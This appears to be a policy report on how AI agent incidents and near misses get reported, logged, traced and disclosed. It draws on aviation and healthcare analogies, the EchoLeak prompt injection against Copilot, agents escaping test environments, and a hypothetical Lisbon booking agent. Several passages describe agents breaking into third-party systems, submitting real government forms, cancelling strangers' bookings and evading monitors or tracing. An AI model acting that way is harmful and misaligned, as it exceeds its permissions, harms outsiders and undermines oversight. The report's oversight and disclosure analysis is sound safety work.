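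The hospital reports contain a little over four harmless incidents for each harmful one (82 to about 19). The true ratio could still be 300 to 1 if staff reported every harmful event but only about one near miss in 70. The reported ratio also depends on the definition of harm. Counting only major harm raises it to more than 80 to 1.

Neither figure comes from AI. An agent, unlike a nurse, can try the same forbidden step thousands of times in a night, so the ratio for agents could be far higher than 300. It could also be lower if companies have few safeguards to stop an agent's first mistake from doing damage.

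### From two reports a year to six hundred

Even so, the figure of 300 helps estimate how much paperwork a reporting rule might create. Suppose a provider's agents cause two harmful events a year. A rule that covers only harm would produce two reports. With 300 near misses for each harmful event, a rule that requires a separate report for every harmful event and near miss would produce 602, or about 12 a week.

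A severity filter reduces the number of individual reports. Suppose 5% of 600 near misses are serious, for example because an agent got past several safeguards before the last one stopped it. The provider would then report 30 near misses individually and could list the other 570 in a summary every three months.

| Rule | Separate reports a year | Summaries a year | Near misses the recipient learns about |
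|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Every near miss separately | 602 | 0 | 600 |
| Harm and serious near misses | 32 | 0 | 30 |
| The same, with the rest in quarterly summaries | 32 | 4 | 600 |

The last rule produces 36 documents and still accounts for every near miss. The summaries can also help when the provider misjudges how serious a near miss is. Suppose it wrongly rates six of the 30 serious near misses as minor, much as OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June that a test with odd activity could continue. Those six would go unreported if there were no summaries, but an official might notice six similar entries in the summaries and ask for details.

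Even with summaries, the provider still has to detect and classify all 600 near misses, and a line in a list contains much less information than a full report. Urgent warnings also can't wait three months. If a blocked cancellation reveals that the hotel's account has dangerous permissions, the hotel should hear about it that day.

Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. They add that, according to evaluators such as METR, a regular schedule also removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. Victims would still need a separate warning straight away.

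### Which events should count

GovAI proposes making companies report near misses. Its proposal to make them report failures in training, evaluation and internal use may matter even more, because all six well-known cases of 2026 happened in training or testing. GovAI points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

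Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a report when an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates are events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. They would require reports of the most worrying events, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control, even if nobody is harmed. Regulators could stop requiring reports of some kinds of event once they understood them well.

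The attack on Hugging Face easily passes this test. So does the first visa application, because it showed that a broken practice page could send a model to a real government website. Later applications also added important information about the company, because those in August showed that the behaviour had continued for three months after the first one.

Some evidence from another industry suggests that many close calls would fail a test of novelty. Energy Safety Canada's *Potentially Serious Incidents Summary* rated incidents on their novelty, how widely their lessons applied and how much change they warranted, and most scored low. Requiring a full report for every such event would take a lot of time and teach readers little.

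Arnold and Llerena's test requires a company to guess what would surprise somebody else. But the company doesn't know what its competitors have already told the government, and it has an interest in finding its own failures unsurprising. Irregular's four clients could each have wrongly judged their intrusions unsurprising. The test is therefore better for deciding how much detail a report needs than for deciding whether to count an event.

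Vague wording is also a problem for the federal guidance. A press release from the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. Under the guidance itself, an incident doesn't have to affect outsiders, and the definition refers to the operator's limits instead of the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release could conclude that an agent's escape within the company's own network didn't count as a control incident.

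The agencies recommend that companies set clear criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, but list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company may rate as minor a near miss that another would treat as a serious incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, says that the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users also still need clarifying. If the hotel's system blocks the Lisbon agent, it is not obvious whether the hotel, the travel agency or the AI company should report the near miss.

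The right threshold also depends on what the reports are for. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber incident reporting to public policy purposes. To protect victims, a rule should require a prompt report whenever an agent enters a third party's system without permission, even if the method is familiar. To learn how controls fail, it should require detailed accounts of new or serious near misses, including those inside the company. Periodic counts are enough to track the rest. The rule could also list other reportable actions, such as sending an unauthorised payment or falsifying a log.

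### Overload and the reward for not looking

One official could read every report from a company with two harmful events a year. At two hours each, the 602 reports would take about 1,200 hours, less than a year of full-time work. But according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), many researchers at the leading AI companies think that hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. If there were 1,000, and blocked attempts outnumbered successful ones by 300 to 1, there would be 300,000 near misses. Reading those reports at two hours each would keep more than 300 people busy for a year, so a rule that covers every near miss needs summaries from the start.

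A harder problem is that companies can report fewer failures by not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do a risk assessment badly, or skip it, if the duty to report arises only from that assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies submit anonymised, combined reports so that nobody is punished for finding problems. Legal protection for early reports could serve the same purpose.

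Monitoring creates a similar incentive. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in testing because there is too much data for people to read. The number of near misses a company finds therefore depends heavily on how good those monitors are and how sensitively they are set.

Suppose two companies each have 600 near misses. The first company's monitor catches 90% of them, so it reports 540, while the second's catches 30%, so it reports 180. Judged by the number of reports, the second company looks three times as safe, although its agents behave just as badly and its monitoring is much worse.

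Regulators could correct for this by requiring companies to test their monitors with staged failures and publish the share caught. Dividing each company's count by that share gives 540 / 0.9 = 600 and 180 / 0.3 = 600, so the companies are equal. In aviation, a study that Wei and Heim cite similarly estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were being reported. Staged failures are probably easier to detect than those of an agent that is trying to hide, so the corrected figures would still be too low. But the correction would stop a company from improving its record by making its monitor less sensitive.

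## Records that show what an agent did and whose it was

A count of near misses can show that a provider has a problem, but not why its agents misbehave. It also doesn't help a stranger who has been harmed by an agent and doesn't know which provider to ask. Both problems call for records made before anything goes wrong and kept until they are needed.

### Working back from the harmful action

Ezell and colleagues based their framework on methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's management. With an AI agent, the investigator likewise starts from the mistake closest to the harm, known in the framework as a cognitive error. The investigator then looks for what in the situation and the system's design made it likely.

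Each of the four stages of the agent's work has its own kind of cognitive error, and any of these errors could explain the cancelled room in Lisbon.

| Error | What might have happened | What the activity log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent overlooks the other guest's name on the booking | A page with the name on it, and reasoning text that never mentions it |
| Understanding | It sees the name but takes the booking for an expired one | Reasoning text that calls the booking expired |
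| Decision-making | It recognises a valid booking and cancels it anyway to complete the trip | Reasoning text that puts the traveller's request first |
| Action execution | It tries to cancel a duplicate of its own booking but enters the wrong number | A plan with one booking number and a tool call with another |

These labels describe what an agent does and don't imply that it has a human-like mind. The reasoning text also has to be read with some caution, because it is not always a faithful account of how the model arrived at an action. The fourth error is the easiest to establish, since an investigator only has to compare two numbers.

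One contextual factor is the request, which may be vague or conflict with other instructions. A tool may be broken, or may give the agent far more access than it needs, as the hotel's account did. In 2024, an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. Information may be missing, wrong or planted by an attacker. To test for these causes, investigators need the user's request, the material the agent read, and details of each tool, including its condition before and after the agent used it.

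System factors are the same every time anyone uses the agent. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software around the model). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Even the developer can find it hard to identify such causes. When OpenAI investigated why an update had made GPT-4o overly flattering, it suspected that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, had together caused the problem. Investigators therefore need a log of every change to the system as well as its general documentation.

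Ezell and colleagues also match each type of record with the causes it provides evidence about. System documentation is mainly evidence about system factors, and details of the tools are evidence about context. The activity log contains evidence about both, and almost all the evidence about cognitive errors. If a provider has deleted the log, investigators can still examine the agent's training and the hotel's permissions, but they will probably never learn which of the four errors caused the guest to lose the room.

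### What belongs in the report

Full logs contain personal data and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report include a limited set of facts. Developers and deployers would keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

| | In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Redacted extracts, or the parts that are not sensitive | Everything that went into and came out of the model and its scaffolding, with times and anonymised user and session numbers |
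| System | Exact version of the model and system, non-sensitive settings, links to public documents | Records of training and evaluation, change logs, scaffolding code |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets an agent do, what it collects about users | Each attempted action and response, how the agent got access, errors, the tool's state before and after |

The version number lets a regulator recognise that reports from different companies concern the same model. Investigators also need it to run the agent again under the same conditions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that there should also be a way to prove which version was running, which the EU's AI Act does not yet define. California's reporting form does not require the version number.

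Another advantage of records from tools is that a different company often writes them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a firm that promises a person approves every external email. Its agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in the chat window. The mail server has a record of the delivery, but the server that grants permissions has no record of an approval covering it. An investigator who saw only the chat would probably believe the firm's promise.

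### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make it reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They reported the problem, known as EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues used the case to find out how much can be learned about such a failure from public information.

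Public advisories gave some information about each group of causes. One system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious input and to stop confidential data from going to an untrusted party. The design of those filters was not public, so outsiders could not tell why they had failed. The main contextual factor was that Copilot could read an inbox to which any stranger could send email, but it was unclear which kinds of email would work in an attack.

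The cognitive error was the most uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a request from its user. That would be an error of understanding, and Microsoft would need to make the model better at telling such commands from user requests. Or Copilot may have recognised the commands as malicious and complied anyway. That would be a decision-making error, and Microsoft would need to change which instructions the model prioritises.

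The missing records could settle this. A log of the email, the intermediate prompts and the output would show what reached the model and which filters it passed through. The model's reasoning text might show how it treated the hidden commands. Documentation of the defences, with a log of Microsoft's changes, would help outsiders judge whether the repair fixed the general weakness or only the researchers' example. Without that documentation, other companies with similar assistants can learn that such attacks are possible but not which defence to copy.

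### Twenty-three experts on security reports

EchoLeak was an attack on an agent, but Ezell and colleagues designed their framework mostly for other failures. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a report should contain when somebody has compromised an agent's security. Two lead authors compared the official definitions of AI systems and AI agents, then combined the views of 23 experts from universities and industry, who are also co-authors. Each expert contributed on their own specialism and did not necessarily endorse the rest. The resulting checklist is well informed, but the paper does not measure how far the experts agreed, and nobody has yet tested the checklist on a set of real incidents.

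The checklist has 17 fields. Several of them separate what an agent could do from what it did:

- Autonomy: how much freedom the design allowed, and how much the agent had at the time. An agent whose code goes live only after a person approves it is very different from one that publishes code all night.
- Tools and delegation: which tools were available and which the agent used, who started the task, and every person or agent that passed it on. The report should also make clear whether the agent was acting with a user's permissions or its own.
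- Memory and data: everything the agent read or changed, and where it came from. An attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory long before it has any effect.
- Interaction: which agents were supposed to take part, which did, and all the messages between them.

The last group matters because every component can work as intended while the combination fails, so investigators may need logs from several companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping such records coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. That works within one company, but the hotel and the travel agency may not share a coordinator.

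The longer a report is, the more it can leak. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company with a legal duty to report mainly to force its secrets into the report. Publishing only totals may not prevent leaks, because a competitor could file carefully designed reports and use the totals to work out what someone else had reported. Someone could also hide confidential information inside a long report. If companies or regulators use AI agents to write or read the reports, attackers can target those agents too.

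One of the checklist's 17 fields is for authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. Investigators need to know which token an agent used, but if a report included a working token, its readers could use it to get into the same account. It would be safer to report an identifying number for the token instead.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of written narrative, with enough reports in each category that no company can be singled out. This is sensible for published statistics, but a report to a regulator would lose a lot of detail. A form with boxes for "form submission" and "government website" could record Anthropic's visa applications, but probably not that the model looked for the real form because the practice one had failed to load. Pustozerova and colleagues also raise the possibility of different levels of detail for the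 public, for reproducing an incident and for courts, which seems better.

### Identifiers for agents

The hotel in Lisbon can trace the agent quite easily because the cancellation came through the travel agency's account. The hotel can ask the agency, the agency can ask its software supplier, and the supplier can find the session and the company behind the model. Most strangers have no such account to start from. The Philadelphia police learned whose model had sent the false murder tip only because Anthropic told them.

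*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees an agent's harmful actions but not the customer account behind them, while the AI company sees the account but not what the agent did outside the company's systems. The attack on Hugging Face had the same problem until the two companies compared records. Police can often link the actions to the account by demanding records from one company after another, but this takes too long to do for every small incident.

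One solution is to give agents identifiers that work like licence plates, a comparison that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes. A pedestrian can write down a car's number without learning who owns it, and the police can look up the owner. Existing technical traces are poor substitutes. Several people may share an internet address, which can also change. The tokens that let an agent into one service don't link its actions there to its actions elsewhere.

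Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, worked out what such an identifier might contain. It would have a unique number for one "instance" of an agent, roughly one user's session, so that investigators could tell the Lisbon booking apart from thousands of others on the same model. The number could come with further information or links to it:

- the company running the agent
- the system card and any safety certificates
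- earlier incidents
- other agents that this one created, or that created it

The hotel's website would receive the number and perhaps the company's name when the agent connected. Auditors and regulators could later get this information from the hotel's records. The traveller's name might be available only to government authorities. A trusted intermediary could hold such details and release them when there was good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

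The main danger of identifying agents is to the people they act for. Stolen records of identifiers could help criminals choose wealthy targets or learn which services a person's agent uses. Losing anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. Identifying agents came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what such identification would mean for the people agents act for. Keeping names out of the visible part of the identifier would help, though a number that stayed the same for months could still reveal a lot about someone's habits.

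Identifiers can also be wrong. Someone might forge one, or attach a real company's identifier to a different agent, and anyone the agent harmed would then blame the wrong company. Digital signatures can prove who issued an identifier, but the recipient also needs proof that it belongs to the agent using it.

### Copied and unlabelled agents

A fingerprint of the model would be simpler than a number for each session, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that it can group agents from the same release but cannot tell one copy from another. If a thousand businesses use the same model, the fingerprint identifies the developer but not which business deployed the agent.

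Agents can also create copies of themselves, hand them parts of a task and shut them down afterwards. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents had used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the plan.

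Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an action to a responsible person or company, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another as an actor with its own goals. Holding providers accountable mainly requires thin identity. If the same company ran eighteen copies of an agent, a court does not have to decide whether they are one agent or eighteen. The court still needs a record of which agent started which, so each copy's identifier should include a link to the original.

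They propose a new kind of corporation that AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. Each of its legal acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners. This could work well for contracts and payments, where the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate. It would help much less with break-ins, because an agent doesn't need the other side's agreement to break in.

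Any identifier is useful only if agents carry it and other people's systems check for it. A bank could insist on one before accepting a payment, but a public web form also has to deal with people and ordinary software, which have no agent identifier, so a missing identifier does not show whether a user is an agent. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents.

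Agents being tested, like those behind the well-known failures of 2026, are especially likely to be unlabelled, because their developers don't expect them to interact with anyone outside the test. A company could cover some of these cases, such as a model submitting a form on a real website, by labelling all traffic that leaves its test network.

### Searching a provider's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to a customer account without labels. When someone reports a harmful agent, an authority such as the police places distinctive text where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference code in a reply to the agent's message. If the agent runs on a commercial AI company's model, that text ends up in a company log linked to a customer account. The authority gives the text and a narrow time window to each likely company, which searches its own logs for a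 match and so doesn't have to reveal other customers' conversations.

In tests on simulated conversations and hacking exercises, this search found every code the researchers had planted. Codes are less reliable on web pages, because the software around an agent may shorten a page before the model reads it. A dishonest customer can also remove codes, so for these cases the researchers planted combinations of less obvious features, such as a topic and a tone of voice. These combinations are harder to remove, but they can also occur in innocent sessions.

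The resulting false matches are a serious problem at a company with many customers. At one setting, the search found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. If 10,000 unmarked conversations were under way at the time, that would mean about 150 false matches for one real one. A stricter setting cut the false matches to 0.2%, or about 20, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. Customers who knew the scheme could also deliberately make the search much less reliable, although this tended to make their agents worse at their tasks. A match is therefore a good reason to look at an account, but not enough on its own to justify closing it.

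The method assumes that the agent is still active, or that someone can predict where it will go next. The Lisbon agent finished its work in minutes. But Chocron and colleagues note that any text the agent has read will do if it is long enough and unique in the period searched. The reference number of the cancelled booking might be enough, without planting anything. Hugging Face could similarly have sent the major AI companies a few distinctive file names from its servers and the times the agents read them. OpenAI might then have found the match days before 20 July.

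But OpenAI would have been searching for evidence against itself. Chocron and colleagues assume that the AI company is honest and that its customer may not be. When a company runs its own agents, it is also the customer, so a regulator might want to see how it searched before accepting that it had found nothing.

The method does not work when people run a model entirely on their own computers, because no AI company has a log to search. Many agents that people install themselves still use a commercial model, so the company has part of the record. The rest may disappear quickly. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the self-hosted agent OpenClaw, found that most of the agent's records are in a hidden folder on the user's computer. These include detailed transcripts of each session, but the software deletes its separate runtime logs after 24 hours.

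### How long the records last

According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic by default stored the data that business customers' systems sent and received for 30 days. It could keep material for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. The researchers recommend a similar arrangement for agents, in which companies keep logs for a fixed initial period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They also recommend a longer initial period when an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts.

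The delays in 2026 suggest that 30 days is too short. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the Medicare breach, and still had the records because the agent was its own. If the agent had belonged to a customer whose logs expired after 30 days, the records would have been deleted up to 24 days before OpenAI detected the breach. The two-year period would not have helped, since it applies only to violations that the company has already detected.

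Some customers have contracts under which the AI company normally stores nothing. Hospitals and law firms may have good reasons to want this, but the AI company then cannot reconstruct an incident or search for a booking number. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting which customers qualify for these contracts. The AI company could also require these customers to keep their own logs, although they would then control the evidence about their own conduct.

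The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would have been long enough for the Medicare breach and the false murder tip. But Pustozerova and colleagues report that amendments to the Act have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some of them. The Act also doesn't specify that logs must include tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Six months may be too short if an attacker gradually tampers with an agent's memory and the effects appear much later.

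An agent's own records can be unreliable, so companies need to keep copies where the agent cannot reach them.

Keeping logs for longer puts the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong at greater risk. The log of the Lisbon trip might include the traveller's passport number and the name of the guest who lost the room. Replacing names with numbers offers limited protection, because attackers can often recover sensitive information from anonymised data (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). A flight, a hotel and two dates may be enough to identify a traveller. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends that companies log selectively and control who can read the logs.

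A company could reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. It might delete full conversations after a few months but keep the times, account numbers and tool calls for two years. The remaining record would still link a cancelled booking to the travel agency's account, but it would rarely show whether the agent had misunderstood the booking or knowingly cancelled it.

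Trade secrets are a different problem, because a company has little reason to delete its own training records and change logs and only wants to keep competitors from seeing them. That justifies letting only investigators bound by confidentiality see the records, but not destroying them or refusing to create them.

At present, authorities may have to wait until after an incident to ask a company to preserve its records. In August, fifteen US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive demanding that the company preserve every record of the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Such a letter can protect only records that still exist when it arrives, and nobody can send one about an incident they have not heard of. GovAI recommends that reporting rules specify in advance what data the developers of the most advanced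 models must preserve, and require more reliable ways of tracing agents.

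## Reports from users, researchers and public databases

Logs are of little use until somebody suspects a failure. While a company is testing an agent, the first person to suspect one usually works for the company. Once customers are using the agent, that person is more likely to be an outsider, such as a traveller with the wrong ticket, a hotel clerk or a security researcher. Outsiders sometimes notice first even during testing, as Hugging Face did.

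### Whom people tell

Complaints about ordinary purchases give some idea of where complaints about AI agents would go. The European Commission's *Survey of Consumers’ Attitudes Towards Cross-border Trade and Consumer-related Issues 2023* (2023), a telephone poll from late 2022, found that a quarter of consumers had had a problem in the past year that gave them reason to complain. Among those who took action, 81% complained to the seller or service provider. According to Wei and Heim, 26% went to the manufacturer and only 10% to a public authority.

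These percentages leave out people who had a problem but did nothing about it. They made up 8% of all consumers, while 17% had a problem and acted. So about 68 of every 100 people with a problem acted. Roughly 55 complained to the seller, 18 to the manufacturer and 7 to an authority, and some complained to more than one. Most of the other 32 thought that complaining would take too long, that the sum was too small or that they wouldn't get a satisfactory answer.

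If people treat agents like other purchases, most complaints about the Lisbon agent will go to the travel agency, which knows little about the model. If the agency forwards half of its 55 complaints to its software supplier, and the supplier forwards half of those to the AI company, the AI company will receive about 14. The share of people who don't complain could also be higher than in the poll, because people have to recognise a problem before they can complain about it. The European Commission found that consumers who knew their rights well reported more problems than those who knew them poorly (28% against 23%), possibly because they were better at recognising them.

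Wei and Heim therefore recommend that model developers and the companies selling services built on their models accept reports from users. In 2025 some developers had no channel for reports of harm, and the existing forms didn't always ask what had happened. According to IRMI, New York's law will let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but they will have to supply the same four items as developers. The guest without a room would not know two of them: why the event qualified as a critical safety incident and whether it involved the internal use of a model.

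Relying on one group of reporters can miss many incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff most often identified new incidents, but reports from patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped. The US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife takes most of its reports from one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also submitted.

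The 91% reporting rate for these collisions applies only to commercial aircraft. Avionics Today (2015) puts the rate for wildlife strikes in general at 47% from 2009 to 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years. Even a mature reporting system can capture nearly all events in one part of an industry while missing about half of them overall.

Overlap between reports can also be used to estimate roughly how many failures everybody missed. Suppose hotels complain about 40 wrongful cancellations, the provider finds 60 in its logs, and 20 are on both lists. The provider found half of the cancellations that the hotels knew about. If it also found half of the rest, the true total is 120, of which 40 are on neither list. This works only if the two lists are independent. If the provider looked mainly at hotels that had complained, the true total would be higher than 120.

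### A flaw report, from discovery to repair

Researchers can find a flaw before it harms anyone. Suppose one of them tests the Lisbon agent on a practice hotel and discovers that it cancels other guests' bookings when the hotel is full, and that agents built on two other companies' models do the same.

Software security has had a routine for such discoveries for decades. The researcher tells the maker privately, the maker gets time to fix the software, and the details become public afterwards. If several makers' software has the same flaw, a coordination centre, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, can contact them all and arrange a common publication date. A public catalogue gives each confirmed flaw a number, so that people can tell when two warnings concern the same problem.

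In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judge that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know which channels existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but had no specific field for its version or how the researcher had accessed it, which developers need to know to repair a flaw. The study found little evidence that AI companies passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness. The researcher in the example would have to work out where to report and fill in several different forms.

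Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace this work. It accepts any kind of flaw or incident and first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory.

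The system then turns the answers into a file that other software can read, suggests recipients and, if the researcher agrees, sends the file to all of them. For the Lisbon flaw, the recipients might be the three AI companies, CERT and an incident database. By default, the system keeps no copy. A shared report might also have helped with the fault in Irregular's tests, since a coordinator could have agreed one publication date with the four AI companies.

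The system was still at the demonstration stage when the paper appeared, and Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Even a good report does not oblige anybody to act. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a case in which academics reported a weakness in several companies' commercial language models. The academics got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time.

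Repairs are also harder than in ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct the faulty code and check that the problem has gone. An AI model's behaviour is probabilistic, so retraining may only make a failure less frequent. The Lisbon agent might cancel a stranger's booking in one of every 50 attempts to book a full hotel, and retraining might reduce this to one in 500. Removing the agent's permission to cancel other people's bookings would prevent all of these cancellations, but only the hotel can do that, and a report sent to three AI companies may never reach it.

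### Who accepts reports, and on what terms

Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, while 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays researchers for valid reports. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems, and those companies were much more willing to accept reports of some kinds of these problems than others.

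| Kind of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Some exclusions are reasonable. A company cannot pay for every false statement by a chatbot, and Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The point about sessions is much weaker for agents, because a user's session may have access to a hotel's reservations or a company's email. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with incidents in a public database and found that vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned unsafe content.

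In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme that comes closer to covering what agents do. It accepts reports of attackers hijacking an agent and of agents taking other harmful actions, if the harm is plausible and material. The Lisbon flaw could therefore qualify even without an attacker. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on some of them.

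A hijacking has to work at least half the time to count. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. If hidden instructions succeed one time in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), assuming the attempts are independent.

Anthropic accepts security reports through a public form and a bounty programme, and lists an email address where users can report jailbreaks and other safety issues. Researchers must apply to join its separate bounty for model safety, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends reports about content elsewhere.

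Researchers also need to know that a company won't sue them. Testing someone else's system can violate computer access laws or the system's terms of use. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, thinks this policy may not cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, someone who tests whether a booking agent treats guests differently by nationality is not obviously doing security research.

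A safe harbour is a promise not to punish outside testers, within stated limits. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer of AI models offered them comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues later found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others, which implies that only about 54 of the 264 companies had one.

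HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies adopting it promise to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to sue the researchers, to waive some of their terms of service and to support the researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment.

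The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If the researcher had tested the Lisbon agent on a real hotel's reservations, the hotel could still have sued, even if the AI company had promised not to. Anyone testing agents should therefore use practice accounts, though some flaws appear only when an agent uses a real system with carelessly set permissions.

Companies may also want to control when a flaw becomes public. CyberScoop reports that, under Anthropic's rules, researchers are not to reveal a vulnerability to the public or a third party without notice from the company. Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing. A delay gives the company time to protect its customers, but it can leave another provider exposed to the same flaw. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* does encourage researchers to work with others in the industry. A clearer rule would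 let a researcher warn every affected provider and a coordination centre immediately, while keeping the details from the public until the flaw is fixed.

### How public databases find their cases

Several organisations collect AI failures in databases that anyone can read. Their methods determine which failures they find.

| Database | Where the cases come from | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from journalists, users and researchers, which editors review | Incidents, each with links to the public reports about it |
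| AIAAIC | Public submissions and published sources, which people select | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation |
| AVID | Submissions from the public | Mostly vulnerabilities and hazards |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that searches news sites and groups articles about the same event | Incidents and hazards |

By December 2024 the AI Incident Database listed 1,130 incidents. Such collections help show what kinds of failure occur, and researchers and officials can use them without any company's permission. But they depend heavily on the press. A failure usually reaches a newspaper only if a witness realises that AI was involved, someone is willing to talk and readers will care about the story. The guest in Lisbon might never realise that AI was involved. Near misses and failures inside a company rarely make the news. The Medicare breach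 happened in June, but a database that relies on the press could not have included it before September.

The press also covers famous companies more than obscure ones. International newspapers will report a false police tip from a well-known model, but they may not report the same mistake by an unknown company's agent. Databases that work mainly in English will miss many incidents in non-English-speaking countries.

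Companies could fill some gaps by submitting reports themselves, but Wei and Heim found little support from industry or government for the independent databases. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database came from civil society, whereas a US directory of dam failures receives material from federal programmes, dam engineers and professional organisations. The AI databases inform what Bovens calls a forum, which questions the provider, but they can't act as one because they have no power to make a company answer.

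CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 for combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports from professionals and an easy way for the public to report. It warned that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Data from a combined system would be comparable only if all three groups supplied the same basic facts.

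### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases rarely record what an agent could do, what triggered its action or whether it acted alone. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a collection to fill this gap, described in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a permanent number, a source and a supporting quotation.

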